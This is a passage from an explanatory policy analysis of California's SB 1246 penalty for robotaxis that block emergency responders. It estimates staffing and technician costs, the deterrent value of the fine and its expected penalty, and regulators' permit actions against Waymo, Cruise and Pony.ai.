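These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If each request took 30 seconds, the same 70 people could clear 140 a minute and no steady backlog would form. Real queues also shrink when cars resolve problems without help, and they can't grow forever because a car that is already waiting doesn't need to send a second request. But in December 2025, demand exceeded what Waymo's staff could handle.

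In this example, keeping up with 100 requests a minute would take 200 assistants, nearly three times as many as were on duty. Few companies would pay that many people to wait for a rare blackout. San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood said at the March hearing that Waymo should be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies", according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. That would work only if the extra people were already trained and equipped, because the backlog builds within minutes.

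Putting urgent requests first would help a blocked fire engine more cheaply. With 70 people each taking two minutes per request, someone becomes free about every two seconds on average. A car blocking an ambulance would get an assistant almost at once if it went to the front of the queue, even with 650 others waiting. Waymo told supervisors that it had created a triage system for operational problems, though SFCTA's account of the hearing doesn't explain how the system ranks them. Waymo would also need to know which car is in the way, and that information may have to come from a dispatcher.

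A queue for remote assistance causes little harm if the waiting cars have pulled over. During the blackout, cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, so Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard.

### Which practices shorten the 30 minutes

An operator worried about the $10,000 penalty could change at least five things. Each might prevent some penalties by keeping cars from getting stuck, but they differ in how much they help once an official has asked for a technician and the 30 minutes have started.

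| Practice | Effect before the request | Effect after the request |
|---|---|---|
| More remote assistants | Cars get answers sooner | Helps if the car can still drive |
| More staff on the emergency line | Officials get through sooner | Small, unless staff let an official move the car |
| Technicians stationed closer | None | Shortens the trip to the car |
| Better towing contracts | None | Speeds up removal of cars that can't drive |
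| Software that needs less help | Prevents some stops | Small |

Technician locations most directly affect whether a company can move a car within 30 minutes. If it needs five minutes to send someone and five more to move the car, 20 minutes remain for the trip, enough to cover four miles at 12 miles per hour in city traffic. Herger cites a Bloomberg estimate that Waymo's San Francisco service area is more than 860 square kilometers, or about 330 square miles. A circle with a four-mile radius covers about 50 square miles, so the company would need at least seven technician bases. It would need more because roads aren't straight and the circles would have to overlap, though technicians could cover more ground where freeways are clear.

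Technicians also have to find the car. According to Slashdot's summary, a Los Angeles tow operator said this can take ten minutes to an hour because Waymo doesn't always provide the precise location. An hour-long search would take twice the 30-minute limit. Sending every tow driver the car's live position and a picture from its cameras might save more time than opening another base.

Towing contracts matter most for cars with dead batteries, crash damage or no steering wheel. An app that offers the job to whoever is nearby may work well when a car only needs a door closed, but it doesn't assure a city that a truck will come during a storm or a street festival. A contract could require a set number of trucks on standby and specify an arrival time. SB 1246's rules on who qualifies as a technician may also exclude some of the people Waymo now hires through Honk. Someone who doesn't qualify could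 still clear the obstruction in time to avoid the larger penalty, but Waymo might violate its duty to dispatch a technician if it sent only that person.

Remote assistants can get a car moving before a technician arrives if the car is working but can't determine how to proceed. A penalty limited to emergencies gives companies more reason to prioritize cars in emergencies than to hire enough assistants for every car. Remote driving of the kind Tesla allows could be even faster, because nobody has to travel and the car doesn't have to plan its own path. It requires a reliable connection and a clear view from the car's cameras, both of which may be missing at a fire.

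In December, the surge in requests from cars also slowed Waymo's answers to first responders, so the emergency line was not fully separate from remote assistance. Dedicated staff for the line would fix that and help officials get cars moving earlier. But the 30-second rule for answering calls is a better reason to staff the line than the $10,000 penalty, because the penalty's 30 minutes may not start until someone answers.

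Better software helps mainly by keeping cars from getting stuck. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% by March 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Those are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how far the total fell. When a car is already stuck, a fire crew still depends on how quickly someone can move it.

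## What the fine would cost compared with faster help

Keeping one technician on duty at all hours would cost a robotaxi operator $438,000 a year, assuming $50 an hour for wages, benefits and a vehicle. That equals about 44 penalties at SB 1246's $10,000 maximum, and no obstruction on public record would clearly have led to even one. The fine therefore gives companies little reason to add technicians. It gives them a much better reason to spend money on moving a particular robotaxi that is blocking a fire engine, because $10,000 would pay for 200 hours of a technician's time.

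### The expected penalty

A company doesn't pay for every violation, because some go unrecorded and a city may not sue over others. The expected penalty per violation is the fine multiplied by the probability that a violation leads to it. If one violation in four leads to a $10,000 fine, the expected penalty is $2,500.

The economist Gary Becker formalized this reasoning in a 1968 essay. As Becker (1974) explained in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the essay, a person commits an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. If the offense gains them Y dollars and they have a probability p of paying a fine f, its expected value is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U measures how much they value each outcome. For an operator that cares only about its average profit, this simplifies to Y − p × f, where Y is the money it saves by employing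 fewer technicians.

Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment affects behavior more than its size does. In the simplified version the two matter equally, so raising the probability from one in four to one in two has the same effect as doubling the fine to $20,000. A larger fine would require a new law, but fire departments could raise the probability themselves by recording when they asked for a technician and when the car left.

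The model can also be used to judge whether $10,000 is enough. For a company to bear the full cost of the harm it causes, the fine must equal the harm divided by the probability that the company pays. If that probability is one in four, a $10,000 fine covers $2,500 of harm, which seems low for an ambulance that reaches a patient half an hour late.

### How many violations a technician post must prevent

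An extra post pays for itself in avoided fines if the number of violations it prevents each year, multiplied by the expected penalty per violation, exceeds its yearly cost. At $50 an hour and one penalty for every four violations, it would have to prevent about 176 violations a year. The table shows how that number changes with the hourly cost and with what courts award.

| Assumed hourly cost | Yearly cost of one post | Violations to prevent if all bring $10,000 | If one in four brings $10,000 | If one in four brings $5,000 |
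|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $262,800 | 27 | 106 | 211 |
| $50 | $438,000 | 44 | 176 | 351 |
| $80 | $700,800 | 71 | 281 | 561 |

Even the smallest number, 27 a year, is more than one every two weeks at a single post. A company would need at least seven posts to keep a technician within four miles of every street in Waymo's San Francisco service area. Staffing those posts at $50 an hour would cost about $3.1 million a year, as much as 307 maximum fines.

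These figures overstate what the fines must cover, because technicians also return stranded cars to service and help passengers, and SB 1246 requires operators to have some of them available anyway. A company could staff a post only when streets are busiest. Staffing it eight hours a day would cost $146,000 a year, about as much as 15 maximum fines.

Paying by the job changes the calculation more. Waymo has paid tow operators about $20 to $24 to close a door. A fast tow in heavy traffic would cost more, but the company would pay only when it needed one. If the expected penalty is $2,500, offering a driver an extra $500 to reach a blocked ambulance sooner pays for itself if it lowers the chance of passing the 30-minute threshold by at least 20 percentage points. The fine could therefore lead a company to pay more for urgent jobs even if it never justified another full-time post. However, a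 bonus only helps if there is a truck nearby.

### What the December 2025 outage might have cost

San Francisco's blackout is the best test of how the penalty would add up on a bad day, but calculating any total requires assuming how many cars would have incurred it.

| Assumption | Cars penalized | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|
| Only the delayed ambulance qualified | 1 | $10,000 |
| All three impeded emergency responses qualified | 3 | $30,000 |
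| Each of the city's 31 calls to Waymo led to one fine | 31 | $310,000 |
| About as many cars qualified as Waymo had to retrieve | 60 | $600,000 |

The assumptions in the last two rows favor the city, because some of the 31 calls were probably about the same car and many of the retrieved cars may not have been near an emergency.

The $600,000 total would pay for less than a year and a half of one technician post. The remote staff who could have prevented the backlog would cost much more. In the earlier surge example, an operator needed 200 remote assistants instead of 70. Keeping the other 130 on duty all year, at an assumed $30 an hour, would cost about $34 million. The company would have to avoid 57 such outages a year to save that much in fines.

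An on-call reserve would be far cheaper. If 130 trained employees normally did other work and answered requests only during a blackout, paying them for 12 hours would cost $46,800. Training and equipment would add to that, but avoiding a single day of $600,000 in fines could justify much of the expense. The penalty therefore gives Waymo a reasonable financial case for creating the emergency workforce that a San Francisco supervisor requested, as long as the company expects courts to award close to the maximum.

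### The fine and Waymo's revenue

Alphabet reports Waymo's revenue only as part of a division called Other Bets, which took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $2.05 billion, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. At that rate, the division takes in $10,000 about every three and a half minutes and $600,000 in a little over three and a half hours. Waymo alone would need somewhat longer because the division also sells internet services.

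Ride counts give a similar picture without requiring an estimate of fares. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state, as Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* from data that companies file with the CPUC. A $600,000 bill spread over that month's rides would come to 39 cents per ride, and a single $10,000 fine would come to less than a cent.

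Despite the division's losses, Waymo can easily pay for either the fines or a technician, since it raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Forty-four fines and one round-the-clock post would each cost about 0.03% of the division's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. The fine is too small to hurt the company much, but the company might still spend a similarly small amount to avoid it, especially if managers also worry about publicity.

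A smaller operator might react differently. A $10,000 fine would matter more to a company with 50 robotaxis and little revenue, but that company would also have fewer cars to get stuck and would find it harder to afford a permanent technician post.

### The cost of the staffing ratio that legislators dropped

Requiring one remote worker for every five robotaxis, a rule the Assembly Transportation Committee removed in June, would have cost far more than the fines. A company with 3,000 active cars would have needed 600 people on duty, 530 more than the 70 that Waymo reported. Keeping those 530 additional people on duty around the clock at $30 an hour would cost about $139 million a year.

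That is an upper bound because it assumes the whole national fleet is active at every hour. The requirement would have covered only California. Herger cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

Mileage gives a better estimate. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, or about 15,100 miles every hour, according to Hubbard's figures. If cars average 15 to 20 miles per hour, 750 to 1,000 are typically on the road at a time. Staffing one worker for every five cars would require 150 to 200 people on duty and cost $40 million to $53 million a year. The extra cost would be lower because Waymo already employs some of these people, but $40 million equals 4,000 maximum fines.

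Most of the added workers would have had little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo's remote staff helped stationary cars in California 161,824 times during the quarter, or about 73 times an hour. If each case took two minutes, two or three people could handle the average load. The count leaves out questions that assistants answer while a car is still moving, and demand varies during the day, but three people is far fewer than 150.

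The Assembly Transportation Committee called a $5,000 penalty for missing the ratio "overly burdensome on such a new industry". If a court had counted each day below the ratio as one violation, a full year of fines would have cost a company about $1.8 million, far less than hiring the staff to comply. The March draft put permits at risk after three violations, which would have given companies a stronger reason to hire.

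### What makes the penalty stronger or weaker

A city has to sue to collect, so an isolated violation may not be worth its attorneys' time. If a case took 60 hours of work at $150 an hour, the city would spend $9,000 to win at most $10,000, and the judge could award much less. Section 38806 has no provision for recovering legal fees.

The city has more reason to sue over many cars at once than over one. If 31 cars blocked responders in one evening, it could use much of the same evidence for all of them and seek $310,000. The chance of a penalty is therefore probably highest after a fleetwide failure and lowest after one car blocks one fire engine. That weakens the incentive for companies to keep technicians nearby, because a nearby technician can quickly move one car but can't clear dozens.

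A lawsuit also costs the company money, even if it wins. Legal fees of $20,000 would be twice the maximum fine for one car, so a credible threat to sue could matter more than the fine itself. An operator might settle quickly or move the car sooner to avoid those fees. A delay in paying the fine weakens the penalty only slightly by comparison. For a company that values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, a $10,000 fine paid two years after the incident is equivalent to about $8,100 paid immediately.

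The separate penalty of up to $5,000 could apply more often than the larger one, because it requires neither an emergency nor a 30-minute wait. Waymo's California cars stopped for remote help about 1,760 times a day in the third quarter. Most of those stops presumably ended soon after an assistant replied, so a court probably wouldn't require a technician for each one. But if cities proved one late dispatch for every 1,000 stops, the maximum penalties would total about $3.2 million a year, slightly more than the cost of seven technician posts.

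A company can avoid that penalty, though, by having someone free to leave at once, even if the trip takes 50 minutes. It would have to pay for more technicians on busy evenings, but not for stationing them closer to where cars get stuck.

Extra posts become easier to justify as the fleet grows. With 1,200 cars around San Francisco, a post would break even at 176 violations a year, or one for every seven cars, which is implausible. If the San Francisco fleet grew fivefold to 6,000, in line with Waymo's plans for its total fleet, the same post would break even at one violation a year for every 34 cars, which still looks high compared with the public record.

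Better software could offset the growth by reducing how often each car needs help. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, but in California the rate of stops for remote help was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. These figures don't yet support the company's forecast, but two quarters are too short a period to refute it, and more than half of the added driving was without passengers.

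### Koopman on small fines and keeping score

When the DMV announced in April 2026 that police could cite driverless cars for moving violations, Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety and an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company" (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). He saw some validity in the argument that "just keeping score" could motivate a company to behave better. He thought the important thing was what happened after a citation, whether or not it came with a fine.

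Koopman was talking about traffic tickets, which are many times smaller than SB 1246's $10,000 penalty. His point still largely applies, because $10,000 is only a few minutes of revenue for the division that includes Waymo. Unlike ordinary ticketing, the law also provides for a running record, through the DMV's quarterly statistics. Judges must weigh previous violations, so a company with a poor record could face larger penalties, up to the same $10,000 limit.

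A record matters more if the DMV acts on it, because the agency can reduce a company's fleet or suspend its permit. At September's rate, Waymo would lose about 51,000 rides for each day without service in California. Even at 20 cents a ride, the lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine. If regulators ignored the record, it would matter mainly to reporters and to cities deciding whether to sue.

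### Could the fine become a price for blocking the road?

A fine can backfire if people treat it as the price of doing something they used to avoid. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied late pickups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parent was at least ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. The six centers dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

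| Average late pickups per center each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may have felt less guilty once they were paying for the extra time. Or they may have feared something more serious, such as losing their child's place, and then learned that a small fine was the worst the center would do.

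The second explanation is more relevant to robotaxis. An operator that now worries about an unpredictable reaction to a blocked ambulance might come to see the $10,000 fine as the full penalty. SB 1246 makes that less likely because it leaves the DMV's powers and cities' other enforcement options in place, so a company that treated the fine as permission to block fire engines would still risk its permit.

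The comparison with late parents is weaker when it comes to guilt. Employees at a robotaxi company may feel bad about delaying an ambulance, but the company decides how many technicians to hire through budgets, where cost is already a major factor. A late parent also gains free time, whereas the company gains nothing from the obstruction itself and saves only the cost of being ready to respond.

The size of the fine matters too. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was close to the market price of the extra care. SB 1246's maximum fine is far more than the cost of sending one technician or tow truck. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fee would reduce lateness. But a robotaxi company may expect to pay only some of the time and less than the maximum, whereas parents were certain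 to pay.

A later study casts some doubt on how general the result is. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Participants expected to be late less when there was a fine, and the researchers didn't find the change in moral attitudes that the guilt explanation predicts. Answers to a hypothetical question are weaker evidence than attendance records from six centers, so the study doesn't overturn the original finding, but it does make it risky to assume that fines usually backfire.

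Neither study observed a company. With a robotaxi operator, the greater risk is probably that the fine changes nothing. A manager who expects two or three violations a year would be weighing a few thousand dollars in penalties against a $438,000 post.

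## How operators responded to permit sanctions and federal pressure

In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, six days after three of them drove into a construction closure. Within another six days, Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in states where the DMV has no authority. Operators have taken cars off the road quickly when a permit was at stake, but there is no recorded case of such a threat leading one to get help to a stuck car faster, the behavior that SB 1246's $10,000 penalty targets.

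| Case | Trigger | Official action | Operator's response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, October 2021 | A test car hit a road divider and a sign | The DMV took away its permit | Fixed the software | Fixed at once; permit back in late 2022 |
| Cruise, August 2023 | Blocked responders, stalled cars, a crash with a fire truck | The DMV negotiated a smaller fleet | Halved its fleet | Within the month |
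| Cruise, October 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian | The DMV suspended its permit | Never regained it and ended its robotaxi service | By February 2025 |
| All companies, July 2026 | Robotaxis in the way of responders | A federal agency demanded changes | Not public | Deadline at the end of July |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars entered a construction closure; one tried to pass a police traffic break | The DMV barred it from freeways | Paused freeway rides nationwide | Within six days of the order |

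### Cruise in 2023

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC let Cruise run its commercial service around the clock. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, within days Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV's only formal sanctions at the time were to suspend or revoke a permit. Instead, it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

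Cruise's decision to halve its fleet was nominally voluntary, but the company knew that the DMV could take its permit. The cut is the closest precedent for a sanction over blocked streets, and Cruise complied quickly. But it is weak evidence about response times, because half as many cars should cause roughly half as many obstructions even if each stuck car waits just as long for help. Cruise didn't disclose how long its cars' stops lasted, so outsiders couldn't check whether help arrived any sooner.

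On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked the person into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit later that month, after claims that the company had shown a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

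Cruise's collapse is weak evidence of what would happen to a company whose only offense was blocking fire engines. Its cars had obstructed emergency responders before the DMV suspended its permits, but the stated reasons for the suspension were a serious injury and doubts about the company's honesty. The summer's incidents may have made the DMV less patient, and General Motors had its own financial reasons to stop.

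The dispute over the video matters for SB 1246 because the law relies on operators' own records of response times. Hiding a slow response could put a company's permit at greater risk than the slow response itself.

By June 2026, the DMV had acted against only one other company, Pony.ai, according to the California State Assembly paper. Its car crashed within 2.5 seconds after a rounding error shut down the self-driving system. The company fixed the software immediately, which satisfied federal officials, but the DMV withheld the permit for about a year and then required a safety driver. The sanction lasted much longer than the fault, which may help explain why the DMV rarely imposed such sanctions.

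By the same count, the DMV took no permit action over San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, although Waymo's cars impeded three emergency responses that day.

### The DMV's powers since April 2026

The DMV's new regulations let it limit how many cars a company runs each day in a given area, and where, when and on what types of road they drive. It can also set limits for weather and speed, or require a test driver or support worker in the car under certain conditions. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem.

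The DMV could use several of these limits to reduce obstructions. A smaller fleet would mean fewer cars that can get stuck at once, and an area limit could keep robotaxis off the narrow streets around a fire station. A worker in the car could drive it out of an ambulance's way in seconds, but requiring one would defeat the purpose of a driverless service. Putting a worker in each of the 750 to 1,000 Waymo cars typically on California's roads would cost $197 million to $263 million a year, assuming a rate of $30 an hour. The DMV would be more likely to require workers only for particular places or events, such as a fireworks show.

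The California DMV also warned that a company whose cars violate an emergency geofence could face permit restrictions or suspension. In a case like the Grant Avenue fire, where a Waymo car blocked the street after the city had twice told companies to avoid the area, the DMV could act without proving that the car stayed for 30 minutes after a request for a technician. But a company could argue that it met its legal duty by directing its fleet to leave within two minutes, even if one car failed to move.

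Police can also report traffic violations through AB 1777's notices of noncompliance. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers. The company must give it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous. The DMV can then ask for video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

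An officer could write a notice for failing to yield to a fire engine after a two-minute delay, far below SB 1246's threshold. But according to the California State Assembly paper, police don't have to send the DMV a copy and have no clear way to confirm that the company passed the notice on. The rules also don't specify what the DMV will do with a notice. There is no public count of notices, and none is known to have led to a permit restriction.

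The November freeway ban is the first prominent use of the DMV's power to limit where a company drives. No report describes the DMV using its new powers because a robotaxi blocked a fire engine or ambulance. The DMV announced no restriction after the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco, when clearing Waymo's stalled cars took two hours.

### The federal warning of July 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warned robotaxi companies in July 2026 to keep their vehicles out of first responders' way. A July 9 report from the radio station KFBK, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026), gave the end of the month as the deadline for changes. It described the message as both a warning and a directive, so it's unclear whether missing the deadline would have broken any rule.

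No company has publicly listed changes it made because of the warning. The improvements Waymo has described, such as its alert for sudden surges in requests for remote help, came after the December blackout and before July. Companies may have made changes privately, but outsiders can't tell how many or whether they worked.

California's data don't show a general improvement after the deadline. Waymo's cars stopped for remote help at the same rate per mile in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, before the warning. The comparison is rough, because fire scenes are a tiny share of all stops and a company could have handled them better without changing the average.

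On August 14, two weeks after the deadline, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to Sacramento, the rest of the Bay Area, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the DMV had approved the same areas in 2025. The CPUC's approval suggests that the federal warning did little to slow Waymo's growth in the state, though it doesn't prove that the company had satisfied NHTSA, a separate agency.

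### The freeway ban of November 2026

In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software could lead them into closed freeway construction zones, and it temporarily restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

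The DMV's freeway restriction on Waymo took effect on November 11. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The restriction covers both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its deployment permit, so the company can't keep testing empty cars on freeways (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

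By November 17, when the ban became public, Waymo had paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that this was the year's second nationwide pause and that Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

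In California, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips because the DMV's order made them illegal. The reason for the wider pause is less certain. It followed the order, but also the Route 101 incident and a widely shared video of the car on Interstate 280. Waymo told reporters that it wanted to "evaluate our performance" and that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. The company may have feared action by other states, or concluded that software that failed near San Francisco could also fail in Phoenix.

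The June recall also shows the limits of a pause. Waymo could take its cars off freeways within days, but five months after the recall they were still driving into construction closures. Similarly, a DMV limit on fleet size could quickly reduce the number of blocked fire engines, but it would not give Waymo more technicians.

SB 1246's $10,000 penalty would probably not apply to either November incident. Passing a police traffic break could count as interfering with a law enforcement operation, but the danger ends within seconds, and the penalty applies only after 30 minutes. The DMV can act on risky driving that a city could not penalize under the new law.

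ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) described the ban as temporary, and Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service. The DMV had not announced an end to the ban by early December.

### The utilities commission's proposal

Robotaxi companies that carry passengers also need authority from the CPUC, which suspends it automatically if the DMV suspends or revokes their permit. A narrower limit such as the freeway ban doesn't trigger an automatic suspension. The CPUC (2025) opened a new proceeding on robotaxi passenger service in August 2025, and *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) proposed the first set of rules on September 4, 2026.

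The proposal contains no rules on emergency response. It covers exemptions from rules for conventional carriers, the return of suspended authority, public information about where and when cars operate, airport service and new types of vehicle. For a car without a steering wheel or pedals, it requires an updated passenger safety plan and notice to passengers, but not a plan for moving the car out of a fire engine's way.

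Zoox wanted the CPUC to restore suspended pilot permits automatically after the DMV restored its own, unless the suspension concerned passenger safety. A company suspended for blocking ambulances might then have avoided a second review, because the people at risk were not passengers. Baker's proposal would require every suspended company to show CPUC staff that it had resolved the problem that led to its suspension. SEIU locals had asked that local agencies also have to approve reinstatement, but the proposal does not give cities that power.

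*California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports that the commission voted 5 to 0 in early December to change its rules on airport service. The commission appears to have voted on a revised version of Baker's proposal. The September version required written notice from commission staff before a company could start driverless service at an airport, but Hale reports that the commission dropped its own approval step. Reports of the vote don't make clear whether the procedure for restoring suspended authority also changed.

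### How permit limits compare with a $10,000 fine

A permit sanction can cost an operator far more than SB 1246's penalty. At September's ridership and an assumed $20 a ride, a 30-day suspension in California would cost Waymo about $31 million in revenue. On average, a 1 in 3,000 chance of that suspension would cost Waymo about as much as a guaranteed $10,000 fine.

If the freeway ban reduced Waymo's California rides by even 1%, the company would lose about $10,200 a day, slightly more than one maximum fine. The actual loss could be smaller, because some riders will accept a longer trip on city streets and parked cars cost less to run.

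The DMV can also act faster than a city, which must file a lawsuit and wait for a judge. It restricted Waymo six days after the Route 101 incident. The DMV can also consider a pattern of short delays, while the $10,000 penalty depends on how long one car blocked responders in one emergency.

But a severe sanction only influences staffing if managers think slow help could lead to it. By June 2026, the DMV had taken formal action against just two companies, and neither case was about obstruction alone. A manager looking at that record might reasonably conclude that construction zones and crashes put the permit at much greater risk than a late technician does. The $10,000 penalty is small, but it applies specifically to failing to clear the way in time.

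### Could response times or court findings affect a permit?

The DMV could use evidence of slow responses in permit decisions, although SB 1246 doesn't require it to. One of the DMV's grounds for acting against a company that tests driverless cars is an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury", in the words of the California State Assembly paper. A robotaxi that keeps an ambulance from an injured patient fits that description.

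The April regulations require companies to report immobilizations, including how many minutes each car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. Some of this data may arrive before SB 1246's reporting duty begins in 2028, and the DMV could use it as a baseline for judging whether companies respond faster once the penalty applies.

However, the definition leaves out many delays because it covers only cars stopped in an active traffic lane that someone must retrieve or drive, in person or remotely. Most of Waymo's stops during the December blackout would probably not have counted, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. A car that blocked an ambulance for 20 minutes and then drove on after advice from a remote assistant could be missing from the reports. Reported time also starts when the car stops, not when an official makes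 a request, so the reports can't by themselves show whether a car exceeded SB 1246's threshold.

A court judgment could fill that gap by establishing how long the obstruction lasted after the request. It could also make it harder for a company to certify that it complies with the law when renewing or expanding its permit. But SB 1246 does not automatically impose a restriction after a certain number of violations.

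Operators have a reason to settle because a judge's finding could affect their permits. A company might be willing to pay the full $10,000 to avoid a finding that it had left an ambulance blocked. Cities could preserve the evidence by sending their dispatch records to the DMV after every serious obstruction, whether or not they sue. The DMV could then require faster help before lifting a restriction, for example by keeping a fleet limit in place until technicians regularly met its response-time guidelines.
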